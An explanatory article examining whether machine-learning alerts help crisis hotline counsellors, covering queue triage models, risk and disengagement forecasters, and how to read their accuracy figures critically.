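# AI early-warning alerts for crisis hotline counsellors: do they help?

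## How does a crisis hotline work, and where could a warning help?

A crisis hotline is a free service that people in emotional distress, including people thinking of suicide, can reach by phone, text message or online chat. The counsellors who answer are trained volunteers or employees, who often need no degree or previous work in mental health to start. Some hotlines use software to decide whom a counsellor should help first. Researchers have also built models that estimate, during a chat, whether the person is in danger or the conversation is likely to end badly. An alert is a message that gives such an estimate to a human responder. An early warning is an alert that comes before the bad outcome, while a different reply could still change it.

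The national line in the United States is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independent centres that has used its three-digit number since July 2022. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) reports more than 23 million contacts since then, including over 15 million calls, 4 million texts and 3 million chats. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that volume in March 2026 was 15% higher than a year earlier and nearly 50% higher than two years earlier.

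The best monthly breakdown comes from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. *Suicide Prevention* (2026) reports 460,264 calls, 119,747 texts and 92,936 chats in September 2025. Texts had more than tripled since July 2022, but calls still made up about two thirds of contacts. The remaining third were texts and chats, which software can process as they arrive.

### One conversation, from first text to close

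The steps are easiest to follow on Crisis Text Line, a US text service that began in 2013 and supplied the data for several of the studies below. When a person texts the service, they get two automated replies saying that a volunteer will join them and inviting them to write a little more, according to Crisis Text Line's *Reach a Volunteer Crisis Counselor*. Meanwhile, the conversation waits in a queue that an algorithm orders by severity, as founder Nancy Lublin described in Tri States Public Radio's *What We've Learned From The Data On Crisis Counseling Via Text Message*. On the text service that *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* examined, an available counsellor simply picked a request from the queue.

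The service says the wait is usually under five minutes. The 988 line generally sends a text to a shared portal, where any free counsellor in the person's state can take it. If nobody answers within five minutes, the text goes to a national backup pool. GAO found that between July 2022 and September 2025, the monthly average wait ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes for texts, but stayed between 31 and 39 seconds for calls. Text conversations last longer than calls, so counsellors take longer to become free and people keep waiting. The order of the queue hardly matters when the wait is 44 seconds, but it might when the wait is 12 minutes.

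Crisis Text Line counsellors complete 30 hours of training. They have one broad aim, to guide the person towards a calmer state, and a great deal of freedom in how they do it. *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (2020) reports an average of 25 messages per conversation, with counsellors' messages averaging 29 words and the other person's 24. Most conversations last between 15 and 45 minutes.

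The counsellor may have other people waiting for a reply. Fichter (2024), in *The 2023 CrisisCrowd Crisis Counselor Survey*, reports that 84% of chat and text counsellors served more than one person at once at least some of the time. The survey covered only 47 US counsellors, recruited through social media and LinkedIn, so the figure is a rough guide to how common the practice is. In the survey, this happened mostly at centres with paid staff, and volunteers did it at only one centre. Officials also told GAO that some counsellors for the 988 hotline handle several texts or chats at once. Some of the hotline's centres also expected counsellors to finish within 15 minutes with a first-time contact who had no immediate plan for suicide, while others allowed an hour.

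At some point the counsellor asks about suicide. *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026) reports that counsellors at Crisis Text Line ask, in order, whether the person has suicidal thoughts, has a plan, has access to the means, and might act within 48 hours. Lublin told her interviewer that the best time to raise the subject was between the eighth and the twentieth message. In a conversation of average length, only five messages remain after the twentieth. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* notes that guidelines suggest at least three risk questions, and that crisis services vary widely in how consistently they follow those guidelines.

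If the answers point to high risk, the counsellor brings in a supervisor, a senior staff member who watches live conversations and can advise or step in. Crisis Text Line's supervisors are paid staff with a master's degree in a relevant field, and Lublin said they watch every conversation around the clock. Not every centre has that cover. Some of Fichter's respondents could always get help during a hard conversation, but others struggled to reach anyone in time.

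The counsellor also tries to agree a safety plan with the person, a set of steps to take when suicidal thoughts return. *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri* (Shields, Adams and colleagues, 2025) lists its six parts: warning signs, ways of coping alone, people or places that offer distraction, people who can help, emergency resources, and steps to make the home safer. Most of the evidence for such plans comes from settings where client and clinician already know each other, and little comes from crisis lines. One counsellor in Missouri told the researchers that breaking down barriers to a single part of the plan can take a whole call.

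If the danger is immediate and the person can neither make a plan nor calm down, the supervisor may call emergency services, sometimes against the person's wishes. Such calls are rare. Active Minds, a mental health nonprofit, says they occur in less than 1% of Crisis Text Line's crises, and Fichter's respondents reported a similar average rate of police interventions without consent on 988.

A conversation typically ends when both sides feel that the person seeking help is calm and safe, and an optional survey follows. *Hanging in the Balance* (Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2025) uses the term "disengagement" for cases where the person leaves before the conversation has been brought to a close. The counsellor then sends a standard set of check-in messages and ends the session. People can leave a text conversation far more easily than a meeting in person, and the counsellor has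 few ways to get them back. The counsellor usually cannot tell whether the person has fallen asleep or given up on being helped.

### What hotlines achieve

Most evaluations ask people who used the service whether it helped. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 adults, on average 13 days after they had called one of 12 centres while suicidal. Nearly 98% said the call had helped them, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves. But the study had no comparison group. Counsellors recruited participants at the end of completed calls and did not approach callers who needed emergency services. The sample therefore leaves out people who hung up partway and people in the gravest danger, the two groups that alerts during a conversation are meant to catch.

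Written conversations seem somewhat less effective at making people feel less suicidal. In an earlier survey of Crisis Text Line users that Gould and colleagues summarise, nearly 90% of respondents found the conversation helpful, but only about half of the suicidal ones felt less suicidal by the end. Young adults with suicidal thoughts who were interviewed for *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* described both good and bad experiences, and the bad ones were typically due to replies that felt robotic or generic.

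Suicide deaths are a more objective measure than satisfaction, and the results are encouraging. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports a time-series study that estimated 35,529 suicides among people aged 15 to 34 after 988 began, compared with 39,901 expected from the earlier trend. The fall was 18.2% in states with the largest growth in answered calls and 10.6% in states with low uptake. PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents' Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026) describes this difference as strong early evidence that the line saves lives, but acknowledges that the data do not show causality. The difference is some evidence for the line, though the fall of more than 10% in states with low uptake suggests that other causes were also at work. An alert to a counsellor cannot help people who never contact the line, and fewer than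 one in five people in crisis use it, according to Wise (2026) in *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?*

In the caller interviews, callers who felt that the counsellor had connected with them, worked on the problem with them and attended to their safety were much more likely to say that the call had helped. If the counsellor's conduct caused the difference, an alert that changed that conduct partway through a conversation could change how the conversation ends. The interviews cannot show whether it did, because the same caller supplied both ratings, and someone who feels better after a call may well remember the counsellor more warmly.

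### Three kinds of alert

Queue ranking happens before a counsellor replies. A model estimates from the opening messages how urgent each waiting contact is, and the software moves the most urgent to the front. This ordering by urgency is called triage. It adds almost no work for counsellors, who still take the next person in line, but the people moved back wait longer.

A risk alert appears during the chat when the messages so far indicate that the person is at high risk of suicide. Low and colleagues used Crisis Text Line conversations to build a model for detecting this risk, and suggest that it could alert a supervisor earlier or give the counsellor and supervisor a second opinion. The useful responses are fairly clear because the hotline already has a procedure for high risk. The counsellor can ask the risk questions sooner, start on a safety plan or call in the supervisor.

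A conversation alert warns about the exchange itself. It comes from a forecaster, a model that estimates after each message how likely the conversation is to end in a given way, such as disengagement. Nguyen and colleagues propose using forecasts to find pivotal moments, when the predicted outcome depends strongly on what the counsellor says next. The software could then prompt the counsellor to take special care over the reply, or tell a supervisor when to step in. The researchers leave testing this idea to future work.

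How much danger a person is in doesn't always match how well the conversation is going. Someone with no thought of suicide may be about to leave because the replies feel canned, and a risk alert would miss this. Someone with a plan and the means may be talking openly to a counsellor who is handling it well. A conversation alert might rightly not go off in that case, though a supervisor would still want to know about it. The two alerts also differ in how much they leave to the counsellor. A warning that the person may act tonight leads to a known procedure, but after a warning that the conversation may be failing, the counsellor still has to work out why and what to write instead.

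### From a correct alert to a better outcome

Suppose a forecaster estimates that a person is about to leave. For an alert to do that person any good, a chain of six things has to hold:

1. The model is right.
2. The alert comes in time for a different reply to matter.
3. The counsellor notices it, perhaps with two other chats open.
4. The counsellor knows a better reply than the one they were about to send.
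5. The counsellor sends it.
6. The person benefits.

Losses compound along such a chain. If each of the six links held in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones had held (an invented figure), the whole chain would hold in about 26% of cases (0.8⁶).

A model's accuracy measures only the first step, whether it can predict how a conversation will end. Researchers usually measure accuracy on stored conversations by comparing the model's estimates with the known endings. Counsellors received no alerts in those conversations, so the test can't show how they would have responded to one. It also doesn't separate problems the counsellor missed from those the counsellor had already noticed, where an alert would only add one more thing to the screen.

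Waiting longer can make a warning more accurate, because the model has more of the conversation to work from, but it leaves the counsellor less time to use the warning. The model of Low and colleagues did about as well on the first three quarters of a conversation as on the whole of it, which could let a supervisor act earlier. On a live line, though, nobody knows when a conversation is three quarters over, and Low and colleagues point out that an alert system would also have to predict its length.

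The fourth link may be the weakest for conversation alerts. A counsellor with 30 hours of training may not know how to rescue a conversation they have let drift, and an alert does not give them that skill. A supervisor might be able to help, if one is free. An alert could also backfire at the last link by pushing the counsellor towards a stock phrase, producing the robotic kind of reply that the young adults in the interview study disliked.

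### How to read an accuracy figure

Three measures describe how well a model does on the first link. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that trigger an alert. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the problem that trigger one anyway. (Many papers give specificity instead, which is one minus the false positive rate.) Positive predictive value, which computer scientists call precision, is the share of alerts that are correct. It matters most to the person who receives the alerts, and it depends on how common the problem is, its prevalence:

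positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 hotline chats, 10 involve a person in immediate danger. A model with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% would flag 9 of those 10 chats and 99 of the other 990. Only 9 of its 108 alerts would be correct, a positive predictive value of about 8%, so a supervisor would open about twelve flagged chats for each person found in immediate danger. If 200 of the 1,000 chats involved immediate danger, the same model would raise 180 correct alerts and 80 false ones, a positive predictive value of 69%. Overall accuracy does not show how many alerts are correct. In the first case, the model would classify 90% of chats correctly, while software that never raised an alert would score 99%.

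The same arithmetic applies to real models, and the choice of test cases can make them look more accurate than they are. Low and colleagues tested theirs on 2,358 conversations, of which 206, or 9%, had ended in a request for emergency services. On the live service the share is below 1%. The other 2,152 people had voiced a wish to die but had no plan, means or time frame, so the test set left out everyone in between, who would presumably be the hardest to classify. The model predicts a supervisor's decision to call for help, which is related to the danger a person is in but doesn't always match it. Where supervisors called too readily or too late, the model will tend to repeat the error.

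Low and colleagues do not claim that their figures justify using the model. They recommend a net benefit analysis, which weighs the benefit of correct alerts against the harm from false ones, including the harm an emergency intervention can cause. To do this analysis, a hotline would need to know what happens after an alert appears.

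## Can software find the most urgent people in the queue?

To build a model that ranks a queue by urgency, engineers collect past conversations and label each one by how much danger the person seemed to be in. They convert the messages into numbers, for instance by counting words and phrases, and adjust the model until it gives high scores to conversations labelled high-risk. Then they test it on conversations they didn't use for training.

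On the live service, the model has only a few opening messages, which may contain little information. The label is usually a counsellor's or supervisor's judgement, because an anonymous service seldom learns what happened to the person afterwards. Both problems recur in the systems below.

### Crisis Text Line and The Trevor Project

In 2013, Crisis Text Line began ranking conversations with a list of 50 words, such as "die", "cut" and "suicide", that staff had picked mostly by instinct. According to its July 2017 post *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, any of these words in the opening messages sent the conversation to the top of the queue and highlighted it in orange. The list wrongly flagged "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" and missed "I am walking towards the bridge".

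The service then switched to a model that uses pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often a phrase and an outcome occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(phrase, high risk) = log₂ [P(phrase and high risk) ÷ (P(phrase) × P(high risk))]

Suppose a phrase turns up in 1% of conversations and 5% of conversations are high risk (both figures are invented). By chance, 0.05% of conversations would have both. If 0.2% do, that is four times as many as expected, and the phrase scores log₂ 4, or 2. The labels came from a survey that counsellors fill in after a conversation. On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model was 90.2% accurate. It raised 52% fewer false alarms than the word list, and its miss rate was 13% lower. Most of the gain was in false alarms, so fewer people would move up the queue without need.

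Its successor, a group of neural networks, identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk in their first conversations, according to Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*. In the service's own example, a person wrote on a busy evening in December 2017 that they had just taken an overdose of lithium. The software moved the message to the top of the queue, a counsellor replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services found the person within an hour. *Detecting Crisis* gives no false positive rate alongside the 86% sensitivity, which makes the figure hard to judge, because software that flagged everybody would have a sensitivity of 100%.

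Waiting times are closer to what a person in the queue would care about. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, report that Crisis Text Line's model cut the median wait for high-risk texters from 8 minutes to 3. The 75th percentile fell from 35 minutes to 11, which may matter more because a quarter of high-risk texters had been waiting at least 35 minutes. These figures are second-hand, from a paper about a different system, and the paper doesn't include other texters' waits or the number of counsellors on shift. If more volunteers had joined in the same period, waits would have fallen anyway.

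It is less clear what the service uses now. According to Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy* (April 2026), it may use automated processes to help order the queue by urgency, but the policy gives no model name, error rate or waiting time. The 86% therefore describes a system from around 2018 that may no longer be in use. Demand remains high, with more texts from people in the United States in 2025 than in any earlier year, according to Crisis Text Line's *Annual Trends*.

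boyd (2022), in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, adds some detail from the boardroom. A founding board member, boyd writes that the service ranks incoming requests during spikes, when there are too few counsellors to go round. She had struggled with the decision for years, because opening messages do not always reveal who needs help most and the signals can be biased. She still concluded that answering in order of arrival would be worse when somebody may be in the middle of a suicide attempt.

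People who gave up before a counsellor answered never got a label, so the model learned nothing from them. Counsellors who saw an orange highlight may also have probed harder for suicidal plans, and so recorded more high-risk cases among the people the software had already flagged. If so, a model retrained on those surveys would repeat some of the earlier model's decisions about whom to flag.

The Trevor Project, a US nonprofit that supports young LGBTQ+ people, addressed the lack of information in opening messages by having people fill in a form before a chat. According to a VentureBeat account from several years ago, people could write a few words about how they felt and choose one of five levels of upset. They also had to answer whether they were having thoughts of suicide and whether they had attempted it before. ALBERT, a compact language model, then estimated each person's risk, and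 the software ranked the queue by that estimate.

The form gives the model much better information than an opening message like "hi, can someone talk". But it is unclear how much the model adds, because a simple rule could use the same form to put everyone who reports suicidal thoughts and a past attempt at the top of the queue, without machine learning. VentureBeat's account has no accuracy figures for either approach.

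### Crisis Message Detector 1, step by step

A much fuller account of a live system comes from outside the hotlines. Cerebral is a US company that provides mental health care online. Its patients, more than 200,000 of them, can message their care team about appointments, medication or anything else, and some write during a crisis. Swaminathan and colleagues built Crisis Message Detector 1 to pick out the messages that a crisis specialist should see. They counted a message as a crisis if it suggested suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence or self-injury. Ambiguous messages such as "I need help" counted too. The system works like this:

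1. Every ten minutes, a script collects the messages that patients have sent in the last ten minutes.
2. A filter searches each message for 275 words and phrases that are common in crisis messages, such as "hopelessness" and "feel terrible". A message with none of them goes no further.
3. A logistic regression scores the rest. It gives weights to phrases of one to five words, adds up the weights for the phrases in the message, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1.
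4. If the probability is above 0.01, the software posts the message to a channel in Slack, a workplace chat program, with the time it was sent and a link to the patient's record.
5. A crisis specialist reads the post, decides what to do, and presses a button to mark the flag as appropriate or inappropriate.

Care staff still see the messages the software does not flag, and company policy requires them to pass any crisis to the specialists. If the software misses a crisis but staff spot it, the person still gets a response, only more slowly.

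The threshold is low because the researchers counted a missed crisis as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists settled on that ratio after saying how many false alarms they would review to avoid one missed crisis. If a message has probability *p* of being a crisis, flagging it is the better choice when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 1/21, or about 0.048. On the researchers' own data, the threshold with the lowest weighted total of errors was 0.01. Swaminathan told Medical Xpress (2024) that the people who use a model should choose the threshold, which in this case meant the clinical teams.

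In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages, and about 0.5% of those messages were about a crisis. The counts below are calculated from the paper's totals and rates.

| October 2022 | Crises | Other messages |
|---|---|---|
| Raised an alert | about 516 | about 266 to 278 |
| Passed the filter but raised no alert | 13 | about 9,000 |
| Stopped by the filter | 4 or 28 | about 92,650 |

Specialists received about 25 alerts a day, of which roughly 17 were correct (a positive predictive value of 66%). That seems manageable for a dedicated team.

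The paper is inconsistent about how many crisis messages the filter screened out. The main table lists 28, but the review of errors covers only 4. The whole system's sensitivity is 97% if the number is 4 and 93% if it is 28. Both percentages could be too high, because the researchers counted an unflagged message as a miss only if somebody passed it to the crisis specialists, and presumed that all the others were harmless.

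The reported specificity of 97% applies only to the 9,795 messages that passed the filter, where about 3% of non-crises raised an alert. The filter had already removed nine messages in ten, so the false positive rate across all messages was about 0.3%. If that rate had been 3%, specialists would have received some 3,000 false alerts that month, and only about 14% of alerts would have been correct.

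A hotline can't count on that kind of help. Many of Cerebral's messages are about things like rescheduling an appointment, and hardly anybody writes to a crisis line about that. An earlier test gives some idea of the harder task. It used 481 stored messages that all contained a crisis term, many of them from patients in the week before a known crisis. The specificity was 12%, so the model flagged nearly nine in ten of the non-crisis messages.

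In the live results for October 2022, the median score of the non-crisis messages was 0.019, above the stated alert threshold of 0.01. More than half of those that reached the model should therefore have raised an alert, but only 3% did. The threshold in live use may have been higher than the one in the paper.

### Nine hours to nine minutes

Swaminathan and colleagues report that response times fell from over 9 hours before the system to 9 minutes with it. The earlier figure is an average from an internal analysis, and Medical Xpress gives it as over 10 hours. In October 2022, the daily median time from a patient's message to a specialist's decision was between 8 and 13 minutes. Nearly all of that time passed before the software posted the message, and specialists then dealt with it in about a minute.

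The 9 hours is a mean and the 9 minutes is a median. A few messages that sit unread over a weekend can add hours to the mean without changing the median. If 90% of messages got a response in 10 minutes and the other 10% took 90 hours, the mean would be just over 9 hours and the median would be 10 minutes. Someone could compare those two figures and report a huge improvement even though response times hadn't changed.

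The two figures also seem to cover different messages. The paper gives the old average for responses to "chat messages", while the new figure covers only messages that the software flagged. The new figure therefore leaves out crises that the software missed, which presumably took longer to reach a specialist. The measured time ends when the specialist presses the button, which may be some time before anyone contacts the patient. There was no comparison group, so any other change at the company between the two measurements could have contributed.

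The software very likely still saved some time, because crisis messages no longer had to wait for a member of the support staff to open them and pass them on. The study cannot show how much time it saved or whether patients came to less harm. The researchers suggest that future studies measure hospital admissions and emergency visits.

### Sahar, and labels made by the staff

Almost everybody who writes to a hotline is in distress, so ranking software has to separate degrees of danger. Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, tried this on Sahar, an Israeli chat line with 400 volunteers. They took 3,309 chats from 2019 to 2023, all with people who had suicidal thoughts, and tried to pick out the 312 in which the person was at imminent risk. This is harder than ranking a whole queue, which also contains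 people who are not suicidal. (An earlier Sahar model, by Grimland and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting suicide risk in real-time crisis hotline chats*, separated suicidal chats from the rest in a set of 17,654.)

The software counted phrases from 38 lists, each representing a psychological factor such as entrapment or tolerance of pain, and put the counts into a logistic regression. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.69. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen high-risk chat above a randomly chosen other chat, so random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1. The positive predictive value was 47% and the sensitivity 49%. At those rates, the model would raise about 330 alerts over the full set of chats. About 154 would be correct, and it would miss the other 158 people at imminent risk.

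These results are weak for an alert, and the way a correct prediction was defined makes them weaker. A chat counted as imminent risk if the volunteer and an on-call supervisor had decided during the chat to involve the police or the online child protection bureau. The model therefore predicts a staff decision, as Low and colleagues' model does. Its strongest predictor was language about a specific plan and an intention to act, which volunteers are supposed to escalate under the hotline's procedure. Levi-Belz and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may have inflated this result.

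They also found patterns that the rules for sending a rescue may not fully explain. Suicidal thoughts without a plan do not routinely lead to a rescue, but they were still associated with a higher chance of imminent risk. Language about depression was associated with a lower chance, probably because people who describe long-standing misery are often not the ones who have just taken pills. A word list that treated "depressed" as an urgent term would therefore move the wrong people up the queue.

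The volunteers' labels also agreed well with expert ratings. Three psychologists rated 600 of the chats without seeing the labels, and their agreement with the volunteers was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the psychologists were also judging transcripts, and did not know whether anyone had gone on to attempt suicide.

A model trained on staff decisions can still be useful. It can apply the staff's usual standard to unread messages in a queue. It can also catch a chat that a busy volunteer overlooked, provided that other volunteers tend to escalate similar chats. It can't learn to detect a kind of danger that staff regularly miss, because the training data labels those cases as low-risk. Tests that use staff decisions as the correct answers have the same flaw, since they count the model as wrong when it is right and the staff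 were wrong. A full transcript may also contain the staff's reaction, such as a counsellor asking for an address, so a model can score well by detecting an escalation that is already under way.

Plan and intent were already the strongest sign a quarter of the way through the Sahar chats. References to self-harm became informative only around the middle, and loneliness tended to come up later. Software that ranks people by their opening messages cannot use any of this information.

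### How often is the label wrong?

*A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* had somebody else read the disputed cases from SafeUT, a text service in Utah and neighbouring states. The researchers trained a neural network on 5,992 SafeUT conversations, of which counsellors had marked about 15% as moderate risk or higher. It had an AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 62% and a positive predictive value of 60%. A simpler model that counted words and word pairs had an AUC of 0.88 but a sensitivity of only 40%, so models with similar AUCs can flag very different shares of the at-risk conversations.

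Four reviewers then read the 65 test conversations on which the network's and the counsellor's risk ratings differed. The counsellor's rating was higher in 32 of them, and the reviewers agreed with the network on 15 of those. The network's rating was higher in the other 33. The paper's table shows the reviewers agreeing with the network on 13 of these, but the text implies about 20. Either way, about half of the network's apparent errors may have been errors in the labels. But the reviewers read only the disputed conversations, so nobody knows how many of the other labels they would have overturned. The network also had the whole conversation to work from, which a queue-ranking model never has.

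Another way is to label the chats more carefully from the start. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, Thomas (2025) used 1,348 chats from krisenchat, a German service for young people. Three trained raters labelled every chat and settled their differences by discussion. The model sorted chats into no suicidal thoughts, suicidal thoughts, and more advanced planning or behaviour, with an average AUC of 0.89.

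That is a good score on cleaner labels, but counsellors' judgements still shaped the sample, because the researchers drew the suicidal chats from those that counsellors had marked as suicidal. They also replaced any supposedly non-suicidal chat that turned out to contain suicidal thoughts, and duplicated test cases from the rarer groups until all groups were the same size. A live queue would include the ambiguous chats and have its own mix of risk levels, so the share of correct alerts could be quite different.

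### Listening to the voice

Most people who contact 988 still phone, and a caller on hold has written nothing for software to rank. Some researchers have therefore looked for signs of risk in the sound of a person's voice. Software can't analyse a caller's voice until a counsellor picks up, unless an automated system asks callers to speak while they wait. Voice analysis therefore suits risk alerts better than queue ranking.

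Iyer, Nedeljkovic and Meyer (2022), in *Using Voice Biomarkers to Classify Suicide Risk in Adult Telehealth Callers*, compared 77 Australian calls at imminent risk with 204 at low risk. Their model correctly classified 99.85% of the 40-millisecond slices of speech, but the researchers had first removed 236 moderate-risk calls, the ones on which a counsellor would most want a second opinion. All the errors came from one caller, whom the model rated as low risk. The caller was overdosing on sleeping tablets and spoke in a flat, even way.

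In *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers*, Su, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reported lower performance on calls to a hotline in northwest China, where their best model had 75% accuracy and 76% sensitivity. They point out that Iyer and colleagues did not use an independent test set, which may explain part of the gap. Su and colleagues' model also had an easier task than a live tool would, because they kept only 164 clear-cut calls out of 525 and human raters had already found the passages in which callers talked about suicide.

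### Language models in 2026

The newest studies use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) used 383 calls to Lebanon's national lifeline. Software at the helpline transcribed the recordings and removed names, so the audio never left the premises. The researchers then fine-tuned several models, training them further on examples from the helpline, to identify high-risk calls. A call was high risk if the operator had recorded a method, an intention to act or a specific plan.

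The best model, which worked from an English translation, found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls in the test set and raised 6 false alarms on the other 42. Its positive predictive value was 73%, but 30% of the calls in the test set were high-risk. On a line where only 5% were, the same error rates would give a positive predictive value of about 25%. The test was also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity is wide, from 67% to 97%.

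Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on operators' labels can at best reproduce the operators' judgement, including their mistakes. They recommend testing their model on consecutive calls as they arrive, because their sample included only calls of five to ten minutes. They also recommend that hotlines tell staff, before the tool goes live, how many extra reviews to expect each week. This is sensible advice for any such system, and hotlines can estimate the number with the arithmetic above.

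In *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs*, Chiba, Luo and colleagues (2026) used both words and voice to assess 154 calls to a Chinese hotline. One model added notes to the transcripts about sobbing, sighing or a trembling voice. A second, fine-tuned model then used the annotated transcripts to sort calls into no crisis, low crisis, and medium to high crisis. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 46% for a general model given the same transcripts without fine-tuning. Without the notes about voice, accuracy fell slightly, to 76%.

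Neither system is ready to rank a queue. Chiba and colleagues classified each call by a majority vote across its five-minute segments. The calls lasted 39 minutes on average, so the result would come only after the call had ended. Ma and colleagues also used complete transcripts, and they suggest uses such as flagging calls for a supervisor to review or deciding whom to follow up first.

Both studies used open models from 2024 and 2025. A hotline can run these on its own machines, which helps with confidentiality, but they are well behind the best models of late 2026, so their poor results without fine-tuning are a bad guide to what current models could do. A stronger model would probably make better use of a short opening message. Testing it would still require a trustworthy label and more than 18 high-risk calls.

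### What happens after a faster answer?

With the same number of counsellors, ranking a queue shortens some people's waits by lengthening others'. Suppose that ten people are waiting and one counsellor becomes free every minute. Moving someone from eighth place to third gets them an answer five minutes sooner and makes each of the five people they pass wait one minute longer, so the total wait stays the same. This is worthwhile if the software is right, because five minutes could be decisive for someone who has just taken an overdose. If it is wrong, five people each wait an extra minute needlessly. Underrating someone urgent can do more harm, since they may slip back each time the software moves somebody else ahead.

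A ranking also doesn't need to be very accurate to be useful. Order of arrival carries little or no information about danger, so even a mediocre score should do better. A model as weak as Sahar's would be a poor basis for calling the police, but it might still be worth using to decide which of two suicidal people to answer first. The case for ranking by software on a busy night is therefore fairly strong, even though the evidence on waiting times is imprecise.

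A faster answer is a benefit in itself, because the person has had less time to act or give up waiting. But none of these studies measured whether people moved up the queue by software had better conversations, felt less suicidal afterwards or were more likely to stay until the end. In the lithium case, the quick reply gave the counsellor a chance to help, but it doesn't show how the counsellor used that chance or whether a slower reply would have been too late.

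The flag itself might affect the conversation. A counsellor who opens a chat highlighted in orange already knows that the person may be in immediate danger. That could lead the counsellor to ask about suicide sooner, which would help someone who has a plan for tonight, but it could also lead them to go through a list of risk questions before the person feels heard. The ranking score is based only on what the person wrote before the counsellor joined, so it cannot reflect how the person responds to the counsellor or whether they are about to leave.

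## Can software tell when a conversation is going wrong?

A model that ranks the queue runs before the counsellor's first message. Software that warns when a conversation is going badly has to keep updating its estimate as messages arrive, which computer scientists call conversational forecasting. Much of the research on it tries to predict personal attacks in online arguments.

### A forecast after every message

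After each message, a forecaster estimates the probability that a particular event will happen before the conversation is over:

forecast after message *k* = P(event | messages 1 to *k*)

On a hotline, the software can forecast whether the person will disengage. The probability might be 0.35 after the person's second message, rise to 0.50 after a clumsy exchange, and fall to 0.30 once the person starts writing at length again.

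Researchers train a forecaster on past conversations, as they do a queue-ranking model, but they remove the last part of each conversation because it would give away the ending. A conversation of 25 messages can produce 25 forecasts but has only one ending, so testing the forecaster requires a rule for turning its forecasts into a single prediction. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual rule, under which the model predicts a bad ending if any forecast passes a threshold, even if every later one is low. Accuracy is the share of conversations in which this prediction matches the ending.

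Accuracy in this sense does not measure timing. A correct warning after the third message counts the same as one just before the person leaves, although only the earlier warning gives the counsellor much time to act.

Tran and colleagues compared 13 models on conversations from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The models had to predict which conversations would end in a comment that moderators removed for hostility. Half of the conversations did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models' accuracy ranged from 63% to 71%. The best model, Gemma 2 9B, caught 76% of the conversations that turned hostile, but raised a warning in 34% of those that stayed civil.

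Gemma also sometimes predicted an attack and then withdrew the prediction, which happened in 15% of the test conversations. The withdrawal was correct in 8.4% of all test conversations and wrong in 6.6%, so it was only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. This matters for any tool that shows a running forecast, as the writing aid ConvoWizard does in online discussions. A counsellor who saw the predicted risk fall after a careful reply could not safely conclude that the danger had passed.

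### The disengagement forecaster

Nguyen and colleagues built a forecaster for Crisis Text Line from conversations held between January 2015 and October 2020. Transcripts don't show why a conversation stopped, so they inferred disengagement from the counsellor's last message. If it contained a stock phrase such as "haven't heard from you" or "stepped away from your phone", or ended with an unanswered question, they counted the person as disengaged. They counted a conversation as successful if the person said in the survey afterwards that the counsellor had helped.

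These two groups leave out many conversations. In the data behind *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations*, only 26% of conversations had a survey response, and 89% of those responses were favourable, so about 23% of all conversations had a confirmed good outcome. Neither group includes people who finished a conversation but skipped the survey, or people who finished one and found it useless.

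The forecaster is RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that is small by current standards. The researchers had to keep the data on their own secure servers, which limited the size of the models they could run. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 conversations, half from each group, and paired each disengaged conversation with a successful one that had the same number of messages. Without the pairing, the model could have scored well by learning that disengaged conversations tend to be short. They also removed the last three messages of each conversation to hide goodbyes and check-ins.

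The model was 73% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a little better than the results on Reddit arguments, perhaps because a hotline conversation has only two participants and the counsellor is trained to follow a structure. But the model only had to distinguish people who left from people who were pleased enough to fill in a survey. A live hotline would also serve everyone in between, and the model would probably do worse on them.

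Disengagement is at least more common than imminent danger, so alerts for it can be correct more often. Suppose the forecaster has a sensitivity of 73% and a false positive rate of 27% (an assumed split, because Nguyen and colleagues report only overall accuracy). If 29% of people leave early, about the rate in a Hong Kong sample described below, 52% of alerts would be correct, against one in twelve in the earlier example where 1% of people were in immediate danger. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) treats the choice of when to raise an alert as a separate problem from the forecast, and a good rule for that choice could improve these odds.

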